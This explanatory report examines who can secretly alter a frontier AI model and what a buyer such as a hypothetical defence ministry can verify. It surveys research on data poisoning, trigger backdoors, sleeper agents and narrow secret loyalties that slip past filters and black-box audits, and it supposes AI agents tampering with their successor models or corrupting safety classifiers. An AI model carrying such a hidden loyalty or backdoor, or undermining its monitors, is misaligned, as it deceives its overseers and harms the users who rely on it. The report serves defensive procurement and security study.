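# Who built this AI model? Provenance and insider risk in frontier models, and what a sensitive user can verify

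## How a frontier model is made, and by whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that software adjusts during training until the model's output fits the training examples. Many people influence these numbers, from the engineers who choose the training text to the contractors who grade the model's answers. A model's provenance is the record of the people, data, code, machines and earlier models that produced it.

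Most customers can do without that record, but a sensitive user, meaning an organisation where a secretly altered model would do serious harm, has more reason to want it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use "integrity" to mean that a system is free from secret or unauthorised changes, and they doubt that market incentives alone will protect it. Unlike an outage, which costs a developer revenue the same day, a hidden change may cost it nothing until somebody finds out.

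In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry wants a model to review its software's code before the software goes into service. The developer it is considering has offices in six countries, buys data labelling from outside firms and rents computers from two cloud providers. If someone had arranged for the model to overlook one kind of security flaw whenever the code followed the ministry's naming conventions, the reviews would look normal and that person could exploit the flaw. The ministry wants to know who could have done this and how much of the answer it could check.

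### From raw text to a running service

There is no agreed number of stages in making a model. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into 32, starting a new stage whenever there is a change in who has access, which files they can reach or how they reach them. Six broader stages are enough to place the main contributors.

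Data collection comes first. Crawlers gather web pages and public code, the developer adds licensed or purchased material, and filtering software removes duplicates and junk. Anyone who publishes on the open web can therefore write text that may end up in a future model's training data, though they can't know whether it will pass the filters. The staff who run the filters can influence the data more reliably. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that changing one routing rule can alter the makeup of a training set without any change to the sources or the training code. Developers also use earlier models to write synthetic training examples, or train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so a new model can depend on people who worked on an old one, perhaps at another company.

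In pre-training, the model works through this material piece by piece, predicting what comes next, and after each batch software adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The run occupies a large cluster of specialised chips. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training. The developer's own training engineers have the broadest access at this stage, but outside companies can also affect the run. Where the developer rents the cluster, the cloud operator's administrators control the underlying hardware. The chip maker supplies drivers and low-level libraries as well as the chips, and a driver update that changes how a chip does its arithmetic can change the course of training.

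A large amount of software maintained by outsiders runs on top of the drivers. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented use in production, traced their dependencies, and counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Laboratories may not run this exact stack, so the figures give only a sense of scale. Early in 2026, attackers exploited this kind of exposure by compromising a dependency in the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and publishing a version of the library that stole users' cloud credentials.

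After pre-training, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a usable one. Staff or contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Other people then compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions guide further training. Batzolis and colleagues treat these two steps separately because whoever curates the sample answers can corrupt the first, while the raters and the builders of the reward model can corrupt the second.

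Post-training deserves more suspicion from the ministry than its modest share of the data suggests. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs to be an insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the making of the model, including the labelling firm's staff and the developer's executives. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider to do better than an attacker who plants text across the web, because the insider can study the filters before writing anything and the developer probably vets post-training data less strictly than web data.

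Evaluators then benchmark the candidate model's abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. They don't change the weights, but whoever chooses the tests and sets the pass marks decides which checkpoint is released. A senior executive may be able to overrule them.

When engineers package a model, they convert file formats and often quantise the weights, storing them at lower precision so that the model runs faster and needs less memory. A model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantised, as Batzolis and colleagues note, so tests on the unquantised version may miss the fault. Downloadable models then usually go through a hub such as Hugging Face, whose operator controls the copy that customers receive. Uploaders can do damage there without manipulating a model's training. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models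 on Hugging Face whose files ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

A deployed model runs with settings outside its weights, including standing instructions, output filters and rules about which version answers which customer. An operator who edits those rules can send the ministry's requests to a different model without changing any model files. Updates can also give the ministry a different model. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, while customers had no public changelog and no way to return to the earlier version. A ministry that ran its own copy of the weights would avoid such unannounced changes, but it would have to check every new version itself. Customers also contribute to the model in a small way, because developers use their conversations and ratings in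 later training.

AI agents also do part of the work. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that edits training code belongs on the list of insiders, because it has much the same access as the engineer who started it and, if it had aims of its own, could tamper with the model that succeeds it.

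### A workforce from many countries

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traces more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States; 41% now work in China and 34% in the United States. Many conference authors are academics, so the figures describe the pool from which laboratories hire, not the staff of any one laboratory. The pattern is similar where names are public. All 11 researchers whom Meta named at the launch of its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were Chinese by birth, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

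Foreign birth is not evidence of bad faith, and a ministry that insisted on a frontier model built only by its own nationals would probably find none. Rapid hiring may be a greater concern, because an employer knows least about its newest staff. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes from the company's registration filing. At least four in five employees had therefore worked there for less than two years.

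### Why the weights carry no names

If the ministry had bought ordinary software, it might have asked for the source code. A reviewer can follow the explicit instructions in code, ask what a suspicious one is for, and often look up who added it and when in the project's change history. A skilled attacker can still hide a flaw in code, but the flaw is in specific lines that a reviewer could find. A file of weights consists of very large tables of numbers. Training sets each number through many small adjustments over all the training data, so no single number stands for a rule, and the file comes with no history of authors. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts, whose behaviour a reader can infer from their contents, from trained artefacts, such as weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone.

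Attackers can use that opacity. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present; in the ministry's case the trigger would be the naming conventions. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, and in experiments a few hundred documents have been enough. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests across many situations, with or without a trigger. Sabotage is cruder and damages the model's abilities or its training. A backdoor need not lower test scores, but a loss of ability does, so Banerjee and Aarne consider it fairly easy to spot.

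### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Evidence about the origin of weights therefore has to come largely from outside them, and the basic tools are older than modern AI. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one weight changes the hash. If the ministry's copy has the same hash the developer published, the ministry holds the same file. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to sign models during training and for users to check the signature at every later step, including when one model is used as an input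 to another.

An attestation is a specific claim about a model or how it was made, signed by a person, an organisation or a chip. It might name the code, dataset and cluster that produced a given set of weights. The signature establishes who vouches for the claim but doesn't prove it true, and claims about weights are unusually hard to verify.

A sceptic can check some ordinary software by compiling the same source again and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for model training. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which many chips add up numbers affects the last digits. Over millions of steps these tiny differences grow, until two untampered runs of the same recipe end in different weights. A hash mismatch therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who controls the training cluster could produce a backdoored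 checkpoint with a valid chain of attestations.

### Three questions in one word

When the ministry asks about provenance, it may want to know whether the file is the one the developer released, whether the developer made the model in the way it describes, or whether everyone who shaped the model acted in good faith.

The answers can differ. If someone swaps the weights on their way to the ministry, the ministry has the wrong file even if every employee was honest and every record accurate. If a worker at the labelling firm slips poisoned examples into post-training, the file is genuine, and the developer's account of the process is true as far as it goes, because the developer did buy those labels from that firm and train on them. The account can also be false without malice, for example if an engineer forgot to log a dataset. Checking the signature would catch the swap but not the poisoned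 labels or the unlogged dataset.

Good faith is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns intentions and because the people involved include strangers whose web pages ended up in the training data. It also doesn't settle what the ministry ultimately cares about. A disloyal engineer may have had access for years and done nothing with it, and honest staff can unknowingly train a model on poisoned public code.

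### Where evidence can come from

One source of evidence is the people involved. A developer can run background checks and limit what any one employee may do alone. The US Department of Defense accredits certain chip suppliers, called trusted foundries, partly because their staff are vetted. Vetting bears most directly on good faith, but it covers only the people somebody has thought to vet. In the ministry's case, that might include the six offices but not the labelling firms or the maintainers of 11,508 packages.

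Access logs, data inventories and signed attestations for each step are evidence of whether the developer made the model as it describes. The developer needs to keep these records from the start. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that training does not repeat exactly, so nobody can reconstruct its history afterwards, and the record kept at the time is the only authoritative one. Anyone who can falsify that record while it is being made can mislead everyone who reads it later.

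The ministry can also examine the model itself, by testing its behavior or searching its weights for signs of tampering. This doesn't depend on the honesty of the people who built the model, but it can miss a backdoor, which doesn't affect behavior until a tester happens on the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne would add monitoring of the model in use, which can limit the harm from a compromised model but gives little information about who compromised it.

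How much of this evidence reaches a buyer depends on which stage of the model's life it concerns. Batzolis and colleagues sorted the provisions of the EU's AI Act, the US risk-management framework for AI and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 by the stage at which each applies. Those that call for documents, logs and reports cluster around distribution and use. Regulators see least of the earlier stages, when developers make decisions about data and how to shape the model's behaviour. The sorting rests on the researchers' judgement, not on a measurement of what companies disclose. If the sorting is right, the ministry can expect much more documentation on how the developer serves its model than on who chose and labelled the data.

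## Setting the requirement: what the supplier must show

If regulators see little of how developers choose data and shape a model, the ministry must ask for that evidence itself, and it has the most leverage before it signs a contract. No supplier could meet a first-draft requirement to show that "nobody hostile shaped this model", because that claim depends on the intentions of countless strangers and names no act that a log could record.

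The ministry can make the sentence easier to check by rewriting it one term at a time. "Nobody" becomes a list of roles with access, such as post-training engineers, labelling staff and cloud administrators. "Hostile" becomes something an employer can document, such as a completed background check, or is replaced by a limit on what any one person could do, whatever their motives. "Shaped" becomes adding a dataset, changing the training code or replacing a checkpoint. "This model" becomes a hash, so that the supplier can't later apply its assurances to a different version.

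Each claim also needs a party that knows the facts and will answer for them. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises a draft clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies. The clause separates four kinds of supplier. The developer trains the model, the operator hosts it, the integrator configures it for a particular use, and the service provider delivers the finished product. The ministry will often sign only with the service provider, which may know nothing about post-training. The provider's signature on a claim about post-training would add little unless the developer signed too.

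The ministry's list might look like this:

| Claim | Who asserts it | Evidence that could support it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| These weights are the ones the developer released | Developer | Digital signature over the hash of the weights | The ministry, if it holds the file |
| The service answering our requests runs those weights with the agreed settings | Operator and integrator | Signed statement from a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor that can report what code it ran); configuration logs | The ministry in part; an auditor with access to the host |
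| The recorded code, data and settings produced these weights | Developer | Training logs, saved checkpoints, hashes of the data, partial reruns | An auditor with the code, the data and a good deal of computing power |
| Only approved data entered post-training | Developer and labelling firms | Inventory of datasets with hashes and named approvers | An auditor inside the developer |
| No single person could change the run or the weights unseen | Developer; cloud operator for its own administrators | Access rules, records of second approvals, results of staged attempts to get round them | An independent security team on site |
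| Everyone with such access passed a stated background check | Each employer | Current access list matched against vetting records | A government vetting agency, mostly for its own nationals |
| No model from an excluded developer helped to train this one | Developer | Record of earlier models and of synthetic data | An auditor; outside researchers in part, if the weights are public |
| Agreed tests found no hidden behaviour of the listed kinds | Developer, or the ministry itself | Test reports, plus tests the developer has not seen | The ministry |

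Every claim in the table is weaker than the sentence it replaces. All eight could hold even if an approved dataset contained a poisoned example, or two engineers approved each other's changes without checking them. But evidence could show each claim to be false. For example, one log entry showing a change with a single approver would disprove the fifth. A supplier may prefer to promise to "follow industry best practice", which no log entry could disprove.

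Most of the checks must be done by someone with access inside the developer. The ministry can verify a signature in minutes on its own machines, but it can't see who approved a dataset unless the contract gives it or its auditor that right.

### What US defence law asks for

Congress has already written part of such a requirement for the US Department of Defense. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025, has five sections that concern who made a model or whether anyone altered it.

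*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, then bind contractors to it through procurement rules. The framework must address data poisoning and other supply-chain risks, adversarial tampering, and theft. It covers source code, weights, development data, training methods and evaluation software as well as the finished system, which matches the table above fairly well. The section also mentions insider threat, but there the term refers to the department's own workforce, not a contractor's engineers.

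Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes a more generous view in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). It argues that sections 1512 and 1513 could help the department prepare for insiders who poison a model's training data. This may be right, because a rule against poisoning applies to insiders as well as outsiders. But the text doesn't specifically require the department to ask how a developer vets its staff.

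*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the department's own cybersecurity policy for AI to cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and serialisation attacks, in which opening a model file runs malicious code. The section does not mention insider threat or data poisoning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The guidance must cover the points in the supply chain where access would let those states compromise a system. Congress set no deadline for it.

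*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes nearest to requiring an account of how a model was made, though it names none of these threats. It sets up a team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's models. The framework must include requirements for documenting the models' development, but Congress left the team to decide what that documentation should contain. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold criticise vague wording elsewhere in the section. They also consider the timetable slow, because the framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments by January 2028, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. They add that the compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model that serves a small planning staff could be exempt.

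Only one of the five sections excludes suppliers by origin. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* bars the department, and contractors working on its contracts, from using AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer the investment firm High Flyer, or companies with certain ties to High Flyer. It allows case-by-case waivers for research, testing, intelligence operations and "mission critical functions". For other companies that are based in or controlled from a "covered nation", or are on certain government lists, the Secretary need only consider issuing guidance to remove their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the ban as covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, but the enacted text is narrower.

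By late 2026 the department had published little. The policy under section 1512 and a progress update on section 1513 were due in mid-June. The deadline for the update had passed when the Washington Examiner ran the opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* in July. A fuller report under section 1512, including an assessment of the risks from models made by companies in "foreign countries of concern", was due on 31 August. There appears to be no public confirmation that the department delivered it, but that doesn't prove it is late, because the law only requires the department to send the report to two congressional committees.

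Progress on section 1513 is likely to be slow for other reasons too. The law tells the department to build on its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors. Law360 reports in *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* that the Pentagon has halted the next phase of what appears to be the same programme, probably in part because businesses were struggling with existing standards. Congress also told the department to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, given the line "speed wins" in a January 2026 strategy memo from the Secretary.

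The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance on buying AI was about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A Senate bill from the same month would add reporting duties for large AI contractors, but the accompanying guidance would be voluntary, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

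### Two powers to exclude a supplier

US agencies can also reject a particular supplier. Under *Title 41, § 4713* of the U.S. Code, the head of any executive agency, including the Department of Defense, can exclude a bidder or block a subcontractor to reduce a supply-chain risk in information technology. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must first jointly recommend the action. The agency then notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object. The agency's head must find in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also notify Congress and give its reasons. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and complete these steps afterwards. An agency can't exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because the supplier is foreign-owned.

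The second power, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it only for national security systems and the technology bought for them. It also requires a written finding and a notice to Congress, but no advance notice to the supplier. If the secretary withholds the reasons, the supplier can't challenge the exclusion in a bid protest or a federal court. Until December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. The secretary now only has to consult procurement or other relevant officials instead.

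Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or secretly add an unwanted function, which would include a resentful engineer acting alone. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" without defining the word, so it is less clear whether it covers such an engineer. Neither power is limited to foreign suppliers, and neither requires proof of tampering. Anthropic, an American developer, has ended up in court with the Pentagon in a dispute that Vincent (2026) covers in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

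Both powers depend heavily on what the buyer wrote earlier. A secretary can use section 3252 only if the specification, the scoring criteria or a contract clause already addresses supply-chain risk. Section 4713 is somewhat looser, because an agency may also consider the risk when it judges whether a bidder is responsible. A buyer that left provenance out of its tender may have no legal basis to act when doubts arise.

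### A clause on "American AI"

The GSA's first draft rule for civilian agencies, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have required contractors to "use only American AI Systems" and prohibited any AI component made, developed or controlled by a non-US entity. Read literally, the ban would have covered open-source libraries maintained abroad, and it is hard to see how any frontier model could have complied.

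A revised draft in June replaced the ban with a preference. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that contractors would have to "maximize" their use of language models developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated companies that no foreign government can compel to compromise the models. Incidental foreign components would be acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control.

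The June draft would also require a contractor to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model or changing a supplier, which would help with the unannounced updates that worry the ministry. The contractor would have to pass the clause's duties down to the developer, operator, integrator and service provider, or collect attestations from them that they had met those duties. Letson and colleagues warn that the second option relies heavily on the attestations being accurate. The draft also bars contractors from deliberately embedding partisan judgments through fine-tuning or the choice of training data, so the GSA was willing to regulate post-training where ideology was concerned. But contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, and without those an auditor could check few of the claims in the table.

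The GSA seems to have noticed the gap. According to Crowell & Moring, it asked the public whether the clause deals adequately with changes to a model that could "covertly affect" government data or decisions while the contracting company stays the same. The contractors' association PSC (2026) objected that the duties the draft would pass down to open-weight developers are unworkable. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the company using them, so that company could not impose the duties by contract.

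Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that by 1 October 2026 the GSA had issued the clause as a deviation from its standard regulations, which lets agencies use it immediately while formal rulemaking follows. The GSA had incorporated some of the public comments, so the issued terms may differ from the June version. Will (2026) found in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

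The European Union relies more on process. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing, and to publish a summary of the training content. Regulators can request the full documentation, but ordinary customers have no right to it.

### Where a company is based and how it made the model

Suppose the ministry has two models on its shortlist. The first comes from a domestic company that has domestic owners and data centres and treats everything about the model's training as a trade secret. The second comes from a foreign laboratory that publishes the model's weights, training data, code, checkpoints and logs.

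A rule about where a company is based would admit the domestic model and reject the foreign one, even if the domestic company had no controls of any kind. There is a serious case for such a rule, because domestic courts can order a domestic company to hand over records and can punish its staff for lying, and a foreign government has less power to force that company to make changes. But the company would not have to show whether one engineer could alter the post-training data without a second approval, or whether the labelling firm that wrote the sample answers was abroad.

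A rule about how the model was made would favour the foreign laboratory. The ministry could run the weights on its own disconnected machines, keep one version indefinitely, and hire researchers to search the data. But the rule doesn't account for pressure on the record-keepers. If the laboratory's government ordered it to plant a backdoor, it could also order the laboratory to falsify the logs. The ministry couldn't expose the forgery simply by repeating the training, because even honest runs produce different weights each time. If the ministry did catch the laboratory lying, it would have little legal recourse.

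A buyer often needs process records to apply an origin rule. Section 1532 bans AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and any successor to it. The text doesn't make clear whether the ban would apply to a model that a domestic start-up trained on DeepSeek's answers. Without a record of which model supplied those answers, the department might never learn that the question arose.

The ministry could therefore ask both suppliers to support the same eight claims and treat location separately, as a question of who can compel whom. The foreign laboratory would have most of its documents ready. The ministry would have to negotiate with the domestic company for an auditor's access to code, data and approval logs, and a company with plenty of other customers might refuse.

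## What an insider could do to a model: experiments and known incidents

A supplier that gives an auditor access spends money and gives up some secrecy, so the ministry needs a good reason to insist on it. Since 2024, researchers have shown fairly well what is technically possible by deliberately corrupting hundreds of small and medium-sized models. There is much less evidence about what people inside AI companies have done.

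### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage is feasible now and takes the least skill. Anyone who can change files on a training cluster can crash jobs or corrupt a checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude damage is detectable, because weights set to zero are visible in the file and random noise makes the model abruptly worse at predicting text than its last checkpoint. In a blog post that preceded their report, Banerjee says developers may be moving too fast to run such checks. He adds that some damage might hurt real work without lowering benchmark scores. Even a drop in scores wouldn't prove sabotage, since training runs also disappoint for innocent reasons.

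Backdoors are feasible too, but the attacker has to trade reach against concealment. Banerjee expects that a backdoor triggered by any American code would probably go off during the developer's own tests. One tied to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect only code containing that phrase. This trade-off matters less to someone attacking a single customer. A trigger based on the ministry's naming conventions is unlikely to come up in the developer's tests, and the attacker doesn't need to affect anyone else's code.

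Secret loyalties cover a wider range of behavior than backdoors. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the party whose interests the model serves its "principal", which might be a hostile state or an executive at the developer. The narrowest loyalties are hard to tell apart from backdoors because they appear in a few situations and lead to a few fixed actions. In the broadest, the attacker supplies only a goal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model must then work out what would help the principal and whether anyone would notice. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but there appears to be no public example of a broad one.

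### How little poison a simple backdoor needs

Much of the recent work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt was dated one year and vulnerable code when it was dated the next. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers had trained it in directly, with full control of the data, which few real attackers would have.

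In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much text an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data. The team included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They normally trained the largest on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

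One hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning the largest models impractical for most outsiders. If success depends on the number of documents instead, an attacker needs no more of them as training sets grow, and has more places to hide them.

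Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because they could measure it during pre-training, though it would be of little use to a spy. They saw the same pattern with a trigger that switched a model from English to German. They also saw it in fine-tuning, with a trigger that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. However, they did not put any of their pre-training backdoors through realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one. They also left open whether complicated behaviours need more documents. The ministry's hypothetical attacker needs a fairly complicated behaviour, since the model has to recognise a security flaw and then not report it.

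In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, with up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models picked up harmful answers and political bias faster. The third test was closest to the ministry's worry, because the poisoned examples contained a security flaw only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models tended to learn this faster too, but the trend was not statistically significant. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions seemed to learn harmful answers and bias more slowly. When the researchers left that family out, the trend toward faster learning in larger models became significant in almost every test.

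Banerjee and Aarne slightly overstate the evidence when they cite both studies as showing that larger models are easier to backdoor. The number of documents in the first study stayed roughly constant as model size increased, and the backdoor result in the second is only suggestive. A safer conclusion for the ministry is that nobody has shown that a model's size protects it.

### Poison that passes the filters

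Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that an attacker may not need to repeat a trigger phrase across 250 documents, where a filter can look for it. They fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him on its own, yet the model took on his persona and behaved badly on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model on the goals of the benevolent Terminator from the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. The link between the trigger and the behaviour came from what the model had already learned about the films.

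In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference in even blander text. They told a "teacher" model to love the United Kingdom and to be brief, then gave it tens of thousands of everyday requests, such as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They discarded every response with a detectable hint of Britain and trained other models on the rest. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, named the UK about half the time when asked in 50 different ways to name a favourite. Models trained on clean responses almost never did.

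The team then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none worked reliably. After a model paraphrased every response, GPT-4.1 still named the UK 44% of the time. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison defeated one of the four versions it was tested on. Another method used a model as a filter and gave it full details of the attack, including the favoured country. That filter was unreliable here but caught all of the Hitler facts, so data of that kind may be easier to stop, at least for a defender who knows what to look for.

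Phantom Transfer is a poor tool for most outsiders, because its effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the dataset. Two thousand poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The main experiments used only poisoned data. Half the data was poisoned in a version with a trigger, where models favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Ronald Reagan. Someone who publishes text on the web can't poison that large a share of a dataset, but an employee who generates synthetic data or a contractor who supplies a whole batch might be able to.

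The trained models also acquired only a preference. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a large gap between naming the UK as a favourite country and secretly working on its behalf, and nobody knows whether innocent-looking data could produce that secret loyalty.

### The first trained loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first models built with narrow secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the cases where it was supposed to. It appeared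 in at most one conversation in 40 when the user's views didn't fit, and one in 100 when a different politician stood to gain.

This precision took about 60,000 training conversations, including counterexamples that taught the model when not to show the loyalty. When the researchers left the counterexamples out, the loyalty also appeared in roughly one in five conversations where it didn't belong. A plain backdoor, in which a set phrase made the model declare its love for the politician, needed fewer than 900 examples.

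Data on that scale gives a filter more chances to catch the poison. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary chat data and had another model rate how suspicious 100 random conversations looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the model gave seven conversations its highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At about 3%, it flagged three, one of which was poisoned. These numbers are tiny, but one correct flag could be enough to start an investigation. Testing the finished models from outside worked much worse. It found nothing when the tester didn't know which politician to ask about, and it usually failed even when the tester did.

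The loyalty was also brittle. An automated auditor given the politician's name and the trigger conditions detected it in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models, and almost never in models trained on diluted poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

Broad loyalties are harder to assess. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) sets three conditions for a secretly loyal model to cause a catastrophe: the attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable and well placed enough to act on it. Banerjee thinks developers' models already meet the first condition or nearly do. He expects them to meet the third once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its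 successors. He is least certain about the second. A developer can monitor a model's written reasoning and all its messages, which no employer can do with a human spy.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also links catastrophe to AI that matches human experts at AI research. In January it judged that testing from outside could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, count against that judgement for narrow loyalties. Even without a catastrophe, a narrow loyalty that distorted a few code reviews could seriously harm the ministry.

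### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

Based on these figures, an outsider could plausibly plant a simple trigger in public text but would struggle with an attack that needs tens of thousands of examples or half of a dataset. The outsider also cannot see the training process, and each later stage of training may weaken the planted text's effect.

Russia's Pravda network shows how uncertain the effects of planting training data are. Its roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles designed for AI web crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model's behavior through its training data. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. Chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost entirely on subjects with few reliable sources, where a web search may have found nothing better.

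An insider can study the filters and choose when to act. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty then has to survive three more months of training. One planted at the very end avoids this, but it may still have to survive the updates that developers make after release.

An insider with access to the servers could replace the approved weights with a separately trained copy. Forethought thinks this could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack if a company can't reliably prevent such swaps, and in January 2026 it suspected that frontier companies couldn't. An insider could also corrupt the software that monitors the model instead of the model itself. Bowers and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's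 inputs or outputs, with just 32 poisoned examples.

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They worry about executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and about junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less attention. They consider criminal gangs unlikely attackers because ransomware pays better for less effort.

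The law deters some of these people more than others. US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the employer granted.

Attackers may come to need less technical skill. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that an attacker would have the company's own AI research agents do the difficult technical work. But the attacker would have to instruct the agents in fairly plain language, and somebody else could read those instructions in a log.

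### What has happened so far

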